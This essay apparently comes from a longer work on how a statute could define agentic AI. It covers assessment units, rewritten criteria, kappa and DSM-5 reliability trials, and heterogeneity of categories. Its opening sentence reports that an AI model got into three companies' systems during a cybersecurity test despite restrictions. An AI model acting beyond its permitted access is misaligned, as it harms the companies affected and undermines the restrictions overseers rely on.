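Assessors can also go wrong by relying on a product's configuration, because restrictions can fail. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Google model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. A criterion about settings should therefore also count behavior recorded in the logs, so that a failed restriction doesn't exclude a product from the definition.

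### Model, product or group of agents

Assessors who agree on the facts can still reach different results if they assess different units. Nannini and colleagues explain that when one company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, EU law treats the model and the system as separate objects. The two companies can have different duties. A statute on agentic AI should likewise specify the unit to be assessed.

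Suppose a company uses the same model for a chatbot and a team of three shopping agents. The planning agent works toward a goal and directs the other two, the search agent looks up prices, and the payment agent buys what the planning agent chooses. An assessor who applies the sample list to what each is set up to do would get the following results.

| Unit of assessment | Criteria met | Agentic AI? |
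|---|---|---|
| The model, with nothing connected | None | No |
| The chatbot, with web search and memory | B, D | No |
| The planning agent | A, E | No |
| The search agent | B | No |
| The payment agent | B, C | No |
| The three shopping agents together | A, B, C, E | Yes |

No single agent qualifies, but the group can shop and pay without supervision. For most duties, the best unit to assess seems to be the product as the customer receives it, plus any agents it starts or sends work to. This unit includes the combination that can do harm, and it gives a developer less reason to split one product into several. It also avoids the circular wording of the June text, because an assessor can identify the group without first deciding whether any member is agentic.

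The boundary will still be hard to draw when one company's agent uses another company's agent for part of a task. The statute could count the second agent's actions when classifying the product that started the task, but place the duty on whoever runs that product. Otherwise, a company that rents out a simple search agent could acquire duties because of a customer's project that it knows nothing about.

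### A catalogue of measurements

A drafter might hope to borrow from the many existing ways to measure agents. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent collected these in a survey and an online catalogue, the Agent Compendium. They sort the measurements under five components of agency: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying logically consistent over time).

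The catalogue is useful for finding tests, but it would make a poor legal definition as it stands. Most of its measurements concern how well an agent performs. An agent that often picks the wrong tool scores low on tool use, but it still acts through tools, and its mistakes could make it more dangerous to a live database than a skilful agent. The catalogue also has no rule for how high a system must score, or on how many components, to count as an agent.

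The components overlap, too. Lassiter and Bent list an index of skill with tools under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, and the ranking of abilities they list under learning and adaptation also includes tool use. A regulator who scored each component separately could count the same ability three times.

The survey presents four rival scales for autonomy, and two of them rate the same agent very differently. The agent that buys air tickets unless its user stops it belongs at the lowest level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale, which is based on how many of its tasks a system can do alone, because it automates only one task. It belongs at the second-highest level of the OECD's four-level scale, which is based on the part a human plays in each action. A statute that required "a high level of autonomy" without naming a scale could cover the agent or exclude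 it.

Lassiter and Bent acknowledge some gaps. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank an agent's generality by the tasks it has mastered but never define mastery. Other measurements, such as the human intervention rate, are closer to what an assessor needs. It records how often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct an agent's work, which an assessor can count from logs. But a low rate could mean either that the agent works well on its own or that nobody is watching it.

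### Two criteria rewritten

Criterion A of the sample list, about pursuing a goal over many steps without new instructions, has no threshold, time window or source of evidence. Criterion C, about changing things outside the session, leaves open whether permission to make a change is enough. Both become easier to apply if the unit is the product as delivered, with any agents it starts or directs. They could then read:

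- **A.** In at least one of ten standard test tasks, or in any task in its logs from the past 90 days, the product took eight or more actions after one instruction, chose at least one of them in response to an earlier result, and received no further instruction or approval from a person.
- **C.** The product's settings allow it to make a change that lasts after its session ends, or its logs from the past 90 days show that it made one. Such changes include sending a message to someone other than its user, making a payment, posting content, starting a program that keeps running, and creating, altering or deleting a file, database record or account. Reading data does not count.

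The statute would need to define a few of these words. In A, an "action" could be a command, the use of a tool or a message to another agent. An approval should count only if the person could see and refuse that particular action. Otherwise, a user who clicked "allow everything" on the first day would seem to supervise the product for months. To check whether the product responds to results, the assessor can repeat a test with one result changed. If the flight is now sold out, for instance, the next action should change.

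One of the tests in Lassiter and Bent's survey treats a task as long if it has eight or more steps. The number eight is a convention, and its use doesn't show that an agent becomes riskier at the eighth step. But two assessors can count the steps and get the same answer, which they often could not do if the criterion were "many steps".

C leaves out approval so that A and C measure different things. A coding agent that asks its user before every edit meets C but not A. SPIDeRR, which makes one calculation on request, does not meet A. It would meet C if a hospital set it up to write scores into patients' records, but not if it only displayed its result. Its status under the EU's definition depends on how one understands "autonomy" and "infers", whereas an assessor applying C would only have to look at its settings.

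The new version of C still gives equal weight to very unequal things, such as a saved note and a payment of €50,000. A law about unauthorised spending could solve this by listing only payments above a stated amount.

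## Testing whether assessors agree

The rewritten criteria A and C look easier to apply than the originals, but we can only be sure if two people apply them separately to the same systems and compare their answers. Psychiatrists ran trials like this for the third, fourth and fifth editions of the DSM. In the DSM-5 trials, pairs of clinicians using the rule for major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28.

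### Calculating kappa

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each said yes as many times as they actually did, but to systems chosen at random. Suppose two assessors classify 100 systems. They both call 40 agentic AI, both call another 40 not agentic, and disagree about the other 20, with each saying yes to ten. They therefore agree on 80% of the systems. Each has said yes to 50 systems, so by chance they would both say yes 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no 25% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

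Now suppose that agentic systems are rare. The assessors both say yes to five systems, both say no to 75, and again split evenly on the other 20. They still agree on 80% of the systems. But each now says yes only 15 times, so by chance they would both say no 72.25% of the time and both say yes 2.25% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 74.5%, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

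| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Both say no | 40 | 75 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Chance of a second yes after a first yes | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of a second yes after a first no | 20% | 12% |

The last two rows make kappa easier to interpret, because kappa is the difference between the two chances they show, as Clarke, Narrow and colleagues explain in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013). When agentic systems are rare and one assessor has called a product agentic, there is only a one-in-three chance that another assessor would say the same. The low kappa is therefore a good reason to be cautious about the label, even though it does not mean that these assessors are less careful than the ones who scored 0.60.

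The same thing happens with real data. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) had 60 people interviewed twice by different interviewers. The two results matched for 80% of people on social anxiety disorder and for 78% on whether they had any anxiety disorder. Yet kappa was 0.29 for social anxiety disorder and 0.55 for any anxiety disorder, which was much more common. It helps to report alongside kappa, as Hoyer and colleagues did, how many of the people who received a diagnosis at least once received it both times. This was 4 out of 16 for social anxiety disorder and 18 out of 31 for any anxiety disorder.

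Kappa also depends on how many hard cases the assessors are given. With the sample list and the error rates assumed for it earlier, two assessors would reach a kappa of about 0.98 if half the systems met none of the criteria and half met all five. They would reach about 0.41 if half met two criteria and half met three. Testing a definition only on clear cases, such as pocket calculators and highly autonomous coding agents, can therefore produce a high kappa even if assessors often disagree about borderline systems.

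### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association tested its draft criteria for DSM-5 at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada between December 2010 and October 2011. According to Clarke and colleagues, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of the patients came back for a second interview with a different clinician. The second interview took place four hours to two weeks after the first, which left little time for anyone to fall ill or recover. The organisers assigned clinicians at random. Neither clinician had met the patient before or knew the other's conclusions.

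The organisers also tried to keep the conditions ordinary. The clinicians included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and trainees, and they had about four hours of training. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria. The organisers did not exclude patients who had several disorders or whose symptoms were unclear.

A precise kappa requires roughly 28 patients with the disorder. For a rare disorder that affects 5% of a clinic's patients, the organisers would need 560 randomly chosen patients to include that many. They therefore sorted patients into groups by their existing diagnoses or symptoms, took a sample from each group, and weighted the results by each group's share of the clinic's patients. They aimed for 50 patients per group but mostly fell short. Of 60 planned tests, each of one diagnosis at one centre, ten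 ended with six patients or fewer in the group and another 11 gave results too imprecise to use.

Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report the results. These are some of the figures for adults:

| Diagnosis | Combined kappa | Kappa at each centre |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.80, 0.75 |
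| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.76, 0.18 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One centre only |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One centre only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (a proposed new diagnosis) | 0.00 | 0.19, −0.04 |

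In Houston, when one clinician diagnosed a patient with PTSD, the chance that the second would too was about 82%, compared with 13% when the first had not. For major depression, the chances were about 52% and 27%.

Regier and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because many patients had several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would then agree only about PTSD. An assessor of AI could face the same choice if a statute defines both "agentic AI" and "automated decision system" without saying whether a product can be both.

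The gaps between centres are at least as worrying as the low averages. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic reached a kappa of 0.76 for mild neurocognitive disorder, but clinicians at UCLA, using the same criteria, reached 0.18. UCLA's patients were much older, typically in their seventies, which may have made a mild disorder harder to tell from normal ageing. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a proposed childhood diagnosis, kappa was 0.49 at a centre where most of the patients tested were in hospital, but 0.11 or lower at two centres that mainly saw outpatients. Regier and colleagues think the disorder is easier to recognise when it is severe and staff can observe the child for longer. Similarly, a trial of an AI definition in one regulator's office could be a poor guide to how well it would work in another.

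### The dispute over what counts as acceptable

The organisers called a kappa of 0.80 or more "excellent", 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and anything lower "unacceptable". Of the 23 usable results, counting adults and children separately, 14 were "good" or better. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that the trials had found "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses". Only one of the 23 results, for major neurocognitive disorder, met Spitzer and Fleiss's older standard of 0.7.

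Critics accused the DSM-5 task force of lowering the standard for reliability. *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, an essay on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, says that kappas above 0.7 had been cited as proof that DSM-III was reliable. In 2012, after the DSM-5 interviews had finished but before the results were public, members of the task force wrote that a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 would be "cause for celebration" and one between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Spitzer and others who had worked on DSM-III objected that ordinary clinicians in the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 overall when they interviewed the same patients separately.

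The organisers had a good answer to that comparison. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians chose which patients to include, and many diagnoses had fewer than six patients. Regier and colleagues add that for a third of the patients, both clinicians rated the same interview, so differences in the questions asked could not have caused disagreement. The DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained interviewers. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the results, points out that the new trials were the first to combine separate interviews at several centres with a statistical plan fixed in advance.

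The organisers also argued, less convincingly, that doctors in other fields do no better. They cited kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for doctors checking for anaemia by looking at the inside of the eyelid. But in another study the organisers cited, on skin infections in children, the researchers had described their own kappas of about 0.4 as poor. Even if all of medicine had the same problem, 0.28 would not be good enough for the decisions that people base on a diagnosis of depression.

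So the critics seem right about the labels, and the organisers seem right about the method. A trial under ordinary conditions will produce lower figures than one under ideal conditions, but it gives a better idea of what will happen when people start using the definition. The acceptable level of agreement should depend on what happens once a system is judged to be agentic. A kappa of 0.45 might be tolerable if the system is then listed in an inventory, but not if the judgement helps decide whether someone has committed a crime.

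What happens after a poor result also matters. Clarke and colleagues say that the trials were meant to inform decisions about DSM-5, not to determine which diagnoses it included. The rule for major depression stayed in the manual unchanged despite its low kappa.

### How much the interview matters

Hoyer and colleagues tested the DIA-X-5, an interview that leaves much less to the interviewer's judgment than an ordinary consultation does. The interviewer reads out fixed questions, and a computer program applies the DSM-5 rules to the answers. Most kappas were between 0.70 and 0.85. The kappa for major depression was 0.77, compared with 0.28 in the field trials, which used the same list of symptoms.

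The fixed questions probably explain part of that gap, but the participants also differed. Most were young, and more than half were university students. Some had no disorder, whereas everyone in the field trials already had psychiatric symptoms. The sample was also small. The kappa of 0.90 for PTSD was based on five people who received the diagnosis twice and one who received it once. One more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.78.

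The field trials themselves give better evidence that the procedure matters. Regier and colleagues analysed generalised anxiety disorder using both the old DSM-IV criteria and the proposed new ones, and the choice made little difference to agreement. They concluded that the low kappas for this disorder and for depression reflected how they had run the trials rather than any change in wording. Surís and colleagues write that researchers could not show that assessors using the criteria of the 1970s agreed until they had developed structured interviews to go with them.

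Even with fixed questions, two interviews with the same person can give different results. In the DIA-X-5 study, people answered the opening question about social anxiety very consistently, with a kappa of 0.83, but the diagnosis, which depends on a long list of further criteria, had a kappa of only 0.29. In 9 of the 12 cases where the two results differed, they differed on only one criterion. This again shows the weakness of all-of rules, where one changed answer can change the result. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, most of the disagreements arose because people described their distress as "much" in one interview and "some" in the other. The threshold between those answers is vague, and training interviewers would not fix that.

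Another widely used interview, the SCID-5, gives the interviewer more freedom. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* reports that the SCID-5's kappas are typically between 0.56 and 0.78 when people take the interview twice. For anxiety disorders, the paper gives 0.34 in Iranian samples and 0.71 elsewhere. A procedure that works well in one country may therefore need to be tested again in another.

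Better agreement also takes time. DIA-X-5 interviews took about two hours on average, including some extra questionnaires, and one took nearly seven. An equivalent for AI would be a fixed set of test tasks, with software that counts the system's actions and applies the three-of-five rule. This would remove many small judgements, but a regulator would have to pay for the testing.

### Do assessors agree about AI?

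No published study appears to have tested whether assessors agree on which systems meet a legal definition of agentic AI. The closest evidence comes from studies of the EU's risk categories and of AI autonomy.

A German study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), classified 106 AI systems used in companies, following the drafts of the EU law then under negotiation. It rated 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

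That 40% measures how often one set of assessors was unsure. It doesn't show how often two sets would disagree, since they could share the same doubts or be confident of opposite answers. The figure is also out of date as a guide to the law, because the EU has since adopted the Act, and in 2026 the Commission consulted on draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* with practical examples. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) now contains 641 classified systems, including the original 106. A second team could easily measure agreement by classifying a sample of these without seeing the recorded answers.

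Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large company an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's risk categories. Of the 67 who used the final version on their own, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. In earlier observed sessions, people struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", and several misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse rather than intended use. The study did not test whether two people would classify the same system alike, but these difficulties show where they might disagree.

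In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, a small study from November 2026, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues asked five AI ethics experts to judge the risk category of the same two systems. All five considered a tool for ranking job applicants high-risk. They disagreed about the other system, which outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three thought it was high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell. The researchers had chosen this system because the fact that decided its category was open to dispute. The split is therefore weak evidence of how much experts disagree about typical systems, but it suggests that they may disagree about borderline ones.

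The same experts checked 15 facts that an AI tool had extracted from the two systems' documentation, and they said the fact was right in 62 of 72 answers. But their agreement was −0.03 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several assessors and missing answers. People giving the same share of yeses at random would agree about 76% of the time, which left little room to do better than chance. If a trial asks only about features the systems obviously have, its agreement score will therefore be almost impossible to interpret.

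For agentic AI, the most relevant study is by Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. Three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making AI agents, and scored five features on a three-level scale. Overall kappa was 0.64, but the features varied a lot:

| Feature | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the developer coordinates the agents | 0.67 |
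| How far the system consults a human | 0.65 |
| How restricted the system's environment is | 0.60 |
| How well people can monitor the system | 0.47 |
| Which actions the system can take | 0.30 |

The average of the five is only 0.54, so the overall figure makes the scoring look more consistent than it was for a typical feature. The result for actions is a particular problem for anyone drafting a definition, because acting in the world is central to almost every account of agency. Kappa was low for actions partly because eight of the ten applications ended up at the highest level, which makes a high kappa difficult. But seven of the ten were also at the highest level for environment, where kappa was twice as high. Cihon and colleagues attribute the disagreement to developers' custom tools and additional software, which make it hard to tell from the code what a system can do. This supports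 checking a product's settings and logs, as the rewritten criterion C requires, instead of relying on its code. All of these figures are rough because only ten applications were scored.

Other studies asked assessors to judge identical written material. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had three legal experts read each technical document in a set and judge whether the system it described complied with the EU Act. Their alpha was 0.651, too low for strong conclusions according to the paper. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI specialists rated how far current systems could automate various work tasks (alpha 0.539) and how much human involvement the tasks would need (0.511). By contrast, *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.93 for sorting developers' survey answers by the level of AI autonomy the developers would accept. The levels were explicit, and everyone read the same answers.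 Deciding how autonomous a product is would be harder, because assessors would first have to find out what it does.

### A field trial for a definition of agentic AI

A regulator could adapt the DSM-5 design to test a definition before it takes effect. Suppose the regulator wants to test the sample list on 200 systems.

The regulator should start by choosing the systems, and should deliberately include many difficult ones. One team could quickly screen many products and sort them by how many criteria they seem to meet. The regulator would then pick 50 from each of four groups: those that seem to meet at most one criterion, two, three, and four or five. Half the sample would then lie right at the cut-off. The screeners should not assess systems in the trial, a precaution the DSM-5 organisers also took. The regulator should also make sure that each criterion is present in many of the systems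 and absent in many others, to avoid another uninterpretable result like the −0.03.

Borderline systems would make up a far larger share of the sample than of the market, so the regulator should report two overall kappas. One would describe the sample itself, and the other would weight each group by its share of the market to estimate how the definition would perform in everyday use. The weighted kappa could be lower if agentic products are rare, even though most everyday cases are easy.

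#### Gathering the evidence separately

Each system would go to two assessors, who would run their own tests and question the developer separately so that they don't inherit the same mistakes. They would also need more than public documents. The tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested could not fill in 38 of its 44 standard facts from one system's documentation and 39 from the other's.

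Agreement between assessors is easier to test for AI than for psychiatric diagnosis, because the regulator can freeze a product's version, settings and permissions so that both assessors examine the same thing. Before answering any questions, each assessor should write down what they take the system to include. Otherwise, a disagreement about the system's boundaries could look like a disagreement about the criteria. appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes companies that struggle to say where one AI system ends and another begins.

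For 50 of the systems, two further assessors could work from the same file of evidence. If they agree much more often than the pairs who gathered their own evidence, the regulator should improve the testing procedure. If they disagree just as often, the problem is more likely to be the wording of the criteria.

#### Choosing the assessors

The assessors should be the kinds of people who will apply the law: regulators' staff, auditors, lawyers and developers' compliance officers. They should get only as much training as they would in practice. The mix matters because people with similar backgrounds might agree on a wrong interpretation. Four engineers, for example, might all read "approval" in the same way, and a court might read it differently. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people with similar professional backgrounds classified 87 requirements of the EU Act,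 and the paper warns that their agreement measures consistency rather than whether they interpreted the law correctly.

The regulator should assign pairs at random, so that some contain two lawyers and others a lawyer and an engineer. Nobody in a pair should work for the developer of the product being assessed. If the law will let companies classify their own products, the regulator could separately ask each developer for its answer and compare it with the independent ones.

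Assessors could agree and still be wrong, so the regulator could include about 20 agents that engineers had built for the trial, with features known in advance. Some might have memory switched off, for example, or be able to make payments through a tool that the brochure doesn't mention. Assessors' answers about these agents would give measured rates of false positives and misses to replace the 5% and 10% assumed for the sample list.

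#### Deciding what the results will mean

The regulator should calculate kappa for each criterion as well as for the final classification, and report raw agreement and a margin of error with each kappa. Overall agreement can be high even when agreement on one criterion is low, as in Cihon and colleagues' study. Assessors should also record the evidence behind every answer, so the drafter can see whether they disagreed because one missed a log entry or because they understood a word differently.

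The regulator should publish its pass mark before anyone assesses a system. One possible rule would require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of kappas reasonably compatible with the results, to be at least 0.40 for incident reporting and 0.60 for licensing. Each criterion would also need a kappa of at least 0.40. These numbers are conventions, like the DSM-5 organisers' labels, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. But if it chooses them after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick numbers that the definition can pass.

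On the 200 systems described above, the sample list would reach a kappa of about 0.65 if assessors made mistakes at the assumed rates. The confidence interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.76, so the list would pass for incident reporting but fail for licensing, which would require a measured kappa of about 0.70. A trial with only ten systems could not establish whether the list passes for either use, because a measured kappa of 0.60 would be compatible with a true kappa anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.

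The rule should also specify what happens after a failure. The drafter could rewrite the weak criteria, improve the tests or attach the definition to a lighter duty. A rewritten definition needs a new trial on different systems, because a drafter who has studied 200 examples can easily write criteria that fit those examples and no others.

If each assessment takes a working day, the 400 main assessments would occupy two people for most of a year. That is a modest amount of work for a licensing law covering thousands of products, but it may be too much for a state inventory. In that case, a smaller trial with 50 borderline systems would at least show which criteria assessors disagree on most.

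## Measuring how much systems in one category differ

Assessors can agree perfectly about which products are agentic AI even if those products have little in common. A some-of rule covers products that meet many different combinations of criteria, and the law then applies the same duties to all of them. Before attaching a duty, a drafter should find out how much members of the category can differ, which takes simple arithmetic, and how much they usually differ, which takes data on real systems.

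### Counting combinations and shared criteria

A rule that requires at least *k* of *n* criteria admits every combination of *k* criteria, every combination of *k* + 1, and so on up to all *n*. The number of ways to choose exactly *j* criteria from *n* is W(n, j) = n! / (j! (n − j)!), where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The number of qualifying combinations is therefore:

W(n, k) + W(n, k + 1) + … + W(n, n)

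The sample list has ten combinations of three criteria, five of four and one of all five, which makes 16.

A similar calculation gives the fewest criteria that two members must share. Suppose two systems each meet exactly *k* of the *n* criteria. Their totals add up to 2*k*, counting any shared criterion twice. If 2*k* is no more than *n*, they may share none. If 2*k* is greater than *n*, they must share at least 2*k* − *n*, which is 1 for the sample list.

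Now suppose that A and C are required and a system must also meet at least one of the other three criteria. Those three can be present or absent in eight ways, and only the case where all three are absent fails, so seven combinations qualify. Any two members share A and C but need not share anything else, so the minimum overlap is 2.

| Rule | Qualifying combinations | Fewest criteria two members share |
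|---|---|---|
| Sample list, any three of five | 16 | 1 |
| Sample list, A and C plus one more | 7 | 2 |
| Sample list, any four of five | 6 | 3 |
| Borderline personality disorder, five of nine | 256 | 1 |
| Major depression, five of nine with a core symptom | 227 | 1 |
| Catatonia, three of twelve | 4,017 | 0 |

The psychiatric counts match those in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020). Major depression has fewer combinations than borderline personality disorder because its diagnosis requires depressed mood or loss of interest, and 29 of the 256 possible symptom sets contain neither.

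A minimum overlap of 1 means that any two members share at least one criterion, but different pairs can share different criteria. Each criterion on the sample list is missing from five of the 16 combinations, so a drafter can't assume that a member meets any particular one. Two members can also meet the same criterion with different symptoms, since the sleep criterion for depression covers both too little sleep and too much. *On the mathematical coherence of psychiatric diagnostic categories* (Olbert, 2014) reports pairs of real patients who had the same diagnosis and no symptoms in common.

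### 636,120 ways to have PTSD

The best-known count of this kind comes from Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013), in *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. DSM-5 sorts the symptoms of PTSD into four groups and requires some from each, as *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD with DSM-IV* explains. A patient needs:

- one of five symptoms of reliving the event, which allows 31 combinations
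- one of two kinds of avoidance, which allows 3
- two of seven changes in thinking and mood, which allows 120
- two of six signs of heightened arousal, which allows 57

Multiplying these gives 636,120. Two patients need not share a single symptom, although both must have been exposed to a traumatic event.

The DSM-IV rule allowed 79,794 combinations, and Galatzer-Levy and Bryant argue that the eightfold increase made the category more amorphous. The increase comes from the longer list of symptoms. DSM-IV listed 17 and DSM-5 lists 20, and each extra symptom doubles the number of combinations a person could have, so three extra symptoms multiply it by eight. The rule admits about 61% of the possible combinations in both editions, so by this measure it did not become looser.

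Major depression has 227 combinations if one counts the nine official criteria, but *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* (Dalgleish, Black and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of 16,400 when the separate symptoms within each criterion also count. A drafter of criteria for agentic AI could likewise raise the number of combinations, without any change in the products, by splitting "uses outside tools" into separate criteria for browsers, email and code editors.

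### Which combinations occur in practice

Researchers need patient data to find out how many of the possible symptom combinations actually occur. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) examined 3,703 outpatients at the start of a large American treatment study and found 1,030 different symptom profiles. According to Dalgleish and colleagues, 501 of these profiles occurred in only one patient each, which means that more than one patient in eight had a unique profile. The most common profile fitted only 67 people, or 1.8%. The profiles varied just as much after Fried and Nesse controlled for severity.

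The main reply is that a few symptom combinations are much more common than the rest. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 155,474 people with symptoms of PTSD, depression, schizophrenia or anxiety in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*. Across the four datasets, the most common 1% of combinations covered 33% to 79% of people. *The many faces of mental disorders*, a National Elf Service commentary on the study, reports that the ten most common combinations covered 55% of those with depression.

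Spiller and colleagues argue that this happens because symptoms tend to occur together. They found the same pattern when they simulated an invented disorder with five symptoms, two of which were enough for a diagnosis. Criteria for AI agents should also tend to be met together. A system that directs other agents usually also uses tools, so some of the 16 combinations on the sample list will be common and others may never occur.

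How researchers measure symptoms also affects how concentrated the profiles look. Fried and Nesse distinguished enough symptoms to allow 4,096 profiles, whereas nine yes-or-no items allow only 512. In *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* (2024), Núñez, Delgadillo and colleagues found that eight profiles covered 55.6% of 2,023 Chileans with high depression scores, and that a quarter had all nine symptoms. But they counted a symptom as present even at its mildest level, which makes having all nine more likely. Similarly, if a regulator ticked "uses tools" for any product with a search button, more products would be likely to meet every criterion on its list.

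### Better measures than a raw count

Nunes and colleagues recommend a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species, called the effective number. To calculate one common version, take the share of systems that have each combination, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Suppose that 100 systems qualify under the sample list. Of these, 60 meet only A, B and C, 20 meet only A, B, C and D, 10 meet all five criteria, and the other 10 each have a combination that no other system has. There are 13 combinations, but the squared shares add up to 0.411, so the effective number is about 2.4. The category is roughly as varied as one with two or three equally common combinations.

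The effective number still treats any two different combinations as equally different. A system with A, B and C is nearly the same as one with A, B, C and D, but the measure treats them as no more alike than a system with A, B and C and one with C, D and E. A distance measure fixes this. The simplest, the Hamming distance, is the number of criteria that only one of the two systems meets. It is 1 for the first pair and 4 for the second.

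Using data from two earlier studies of depression, Nunes and colleagues calculated an average Hamming distance of about 3, meaning that two patients differed on about three of the nine criteria on average. If all 227 combinations were equally common, the average would be about 4.1. Depressed patients are therefore more alike than the number of possible combinations suggests.

Another common measure, the Jaccard distance, ignores criteria that both members lack. The choice of measure can change the result. One of the two depression studies was more varied than both combined on the Jaccard distance, but not on the Hamming distance. The Hamming distance seems better for a legal duty, because if neither of two systems can spend money, that similarity may matter to the regulator.

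### Are members more alike than a random group?

An average distance is hard to judge without a comparison. Newson, Pastukh and Thiagarajan (2021), in *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, provided one for ten disorders. They used 107,349 adults' answers to an online questionnaire about 47 symptoms to work out who would meet the symptom criteria for each disorder, then calculated the percentage of symptoms on which pairs of people differed.

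| Pairs of people | Average share of symptoms that differed |
|---|---|
| Both with PTSD (the most alike) | 37.9% |
| Both with autism (the least alike) | 44.9% |
| From a random group with any of the ten disorders | 40.5% |
| With two different disorders, leaving out people who had both | 41.8% |

Knowing that two people shared a diagnosis therefore gave almost no information about how similar their symptoms were overall. The criteria also left out many people with serious problems. Of people with five or more severe symptoms, 58.7% did not meet the criteria for any of the ten disorders.

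The random groups contained only people who met the criteria for at least one disorder, so the study does not show that diagnoses fail to separate ill people from healthy ones. Most of the 47 symptoms are also irrelevant to any given diagnosis. People with a disorder had 20 severe symptoms on average, but the criteria require only three to six, so the comparison depends mostly on symptoms outside the criteria. The 58.7% figure is uncertain too, because some of those people may have had a disorder outside the ten, and Newson and colleagues left sleep problems out of their version of the depression criteria. Participants had also chosen to take an online mental health test, so the sample may not be representative.

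A regulator could use this method but should compare systems only on features relevant to the duty. Two agents may differ in price, language and speed without needing different safeguards. The random group should include products outside the category, so that the regulator can test whether the label helps predict which safeguards a product needs. If two products labelled agentic are no more alike in the damage they can do than two products chosen at random, the label is a poor guide.

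### Two agentic systems that share one criterion

The voice assistant described earlier, which orders detergent when its owner asks, meets B, C and D. The heating program, which runs for weeks through one fixed connection, meets A and C. If the program heated an office building and also directed a separate agent on each floor, it would meet E as well.

Both systems qualify as agentic AI under the sample list, but they share only criterion C. Suppose a statute requires logging, incident reporting and human approval of each action for all agentic AI.

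| Duty | Voice assistant | Heating program |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Easy, since the owner can confirm the item and price | Impractical, since staff might get hundreds of requests a day and approve them unread |
| Logging | Useful for disputed orders, but recordings made at home create a privacy risk | Useful for tracing which agent caused a fault, with little private data |
| Incident reporting | Rarely worthwhile, since most mistakes are a wrong parcel | Worthwhile, since a failure in winter could burst pipes or harm tenants |

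Human approval is the least suitable requirement for the heating program, which would be safer with a permitted temperature range, an alarm and a manual override. A better statute would require human approval for payments above a stated amount, and preset limits for systems that run unattended.

Logging makes sense for both systems because the one criterion they share is the ability to make changes, which someone may later need to trace. The statute could reduce the privacy risk by requiring a record of every lasting change but not of the rest of the conversation. Incident reporting can also cover both systems if the statute defines an incident by its harm, such as an injury or a loss above a certain sum, and the assistant's developer would then have almost nothing to report.

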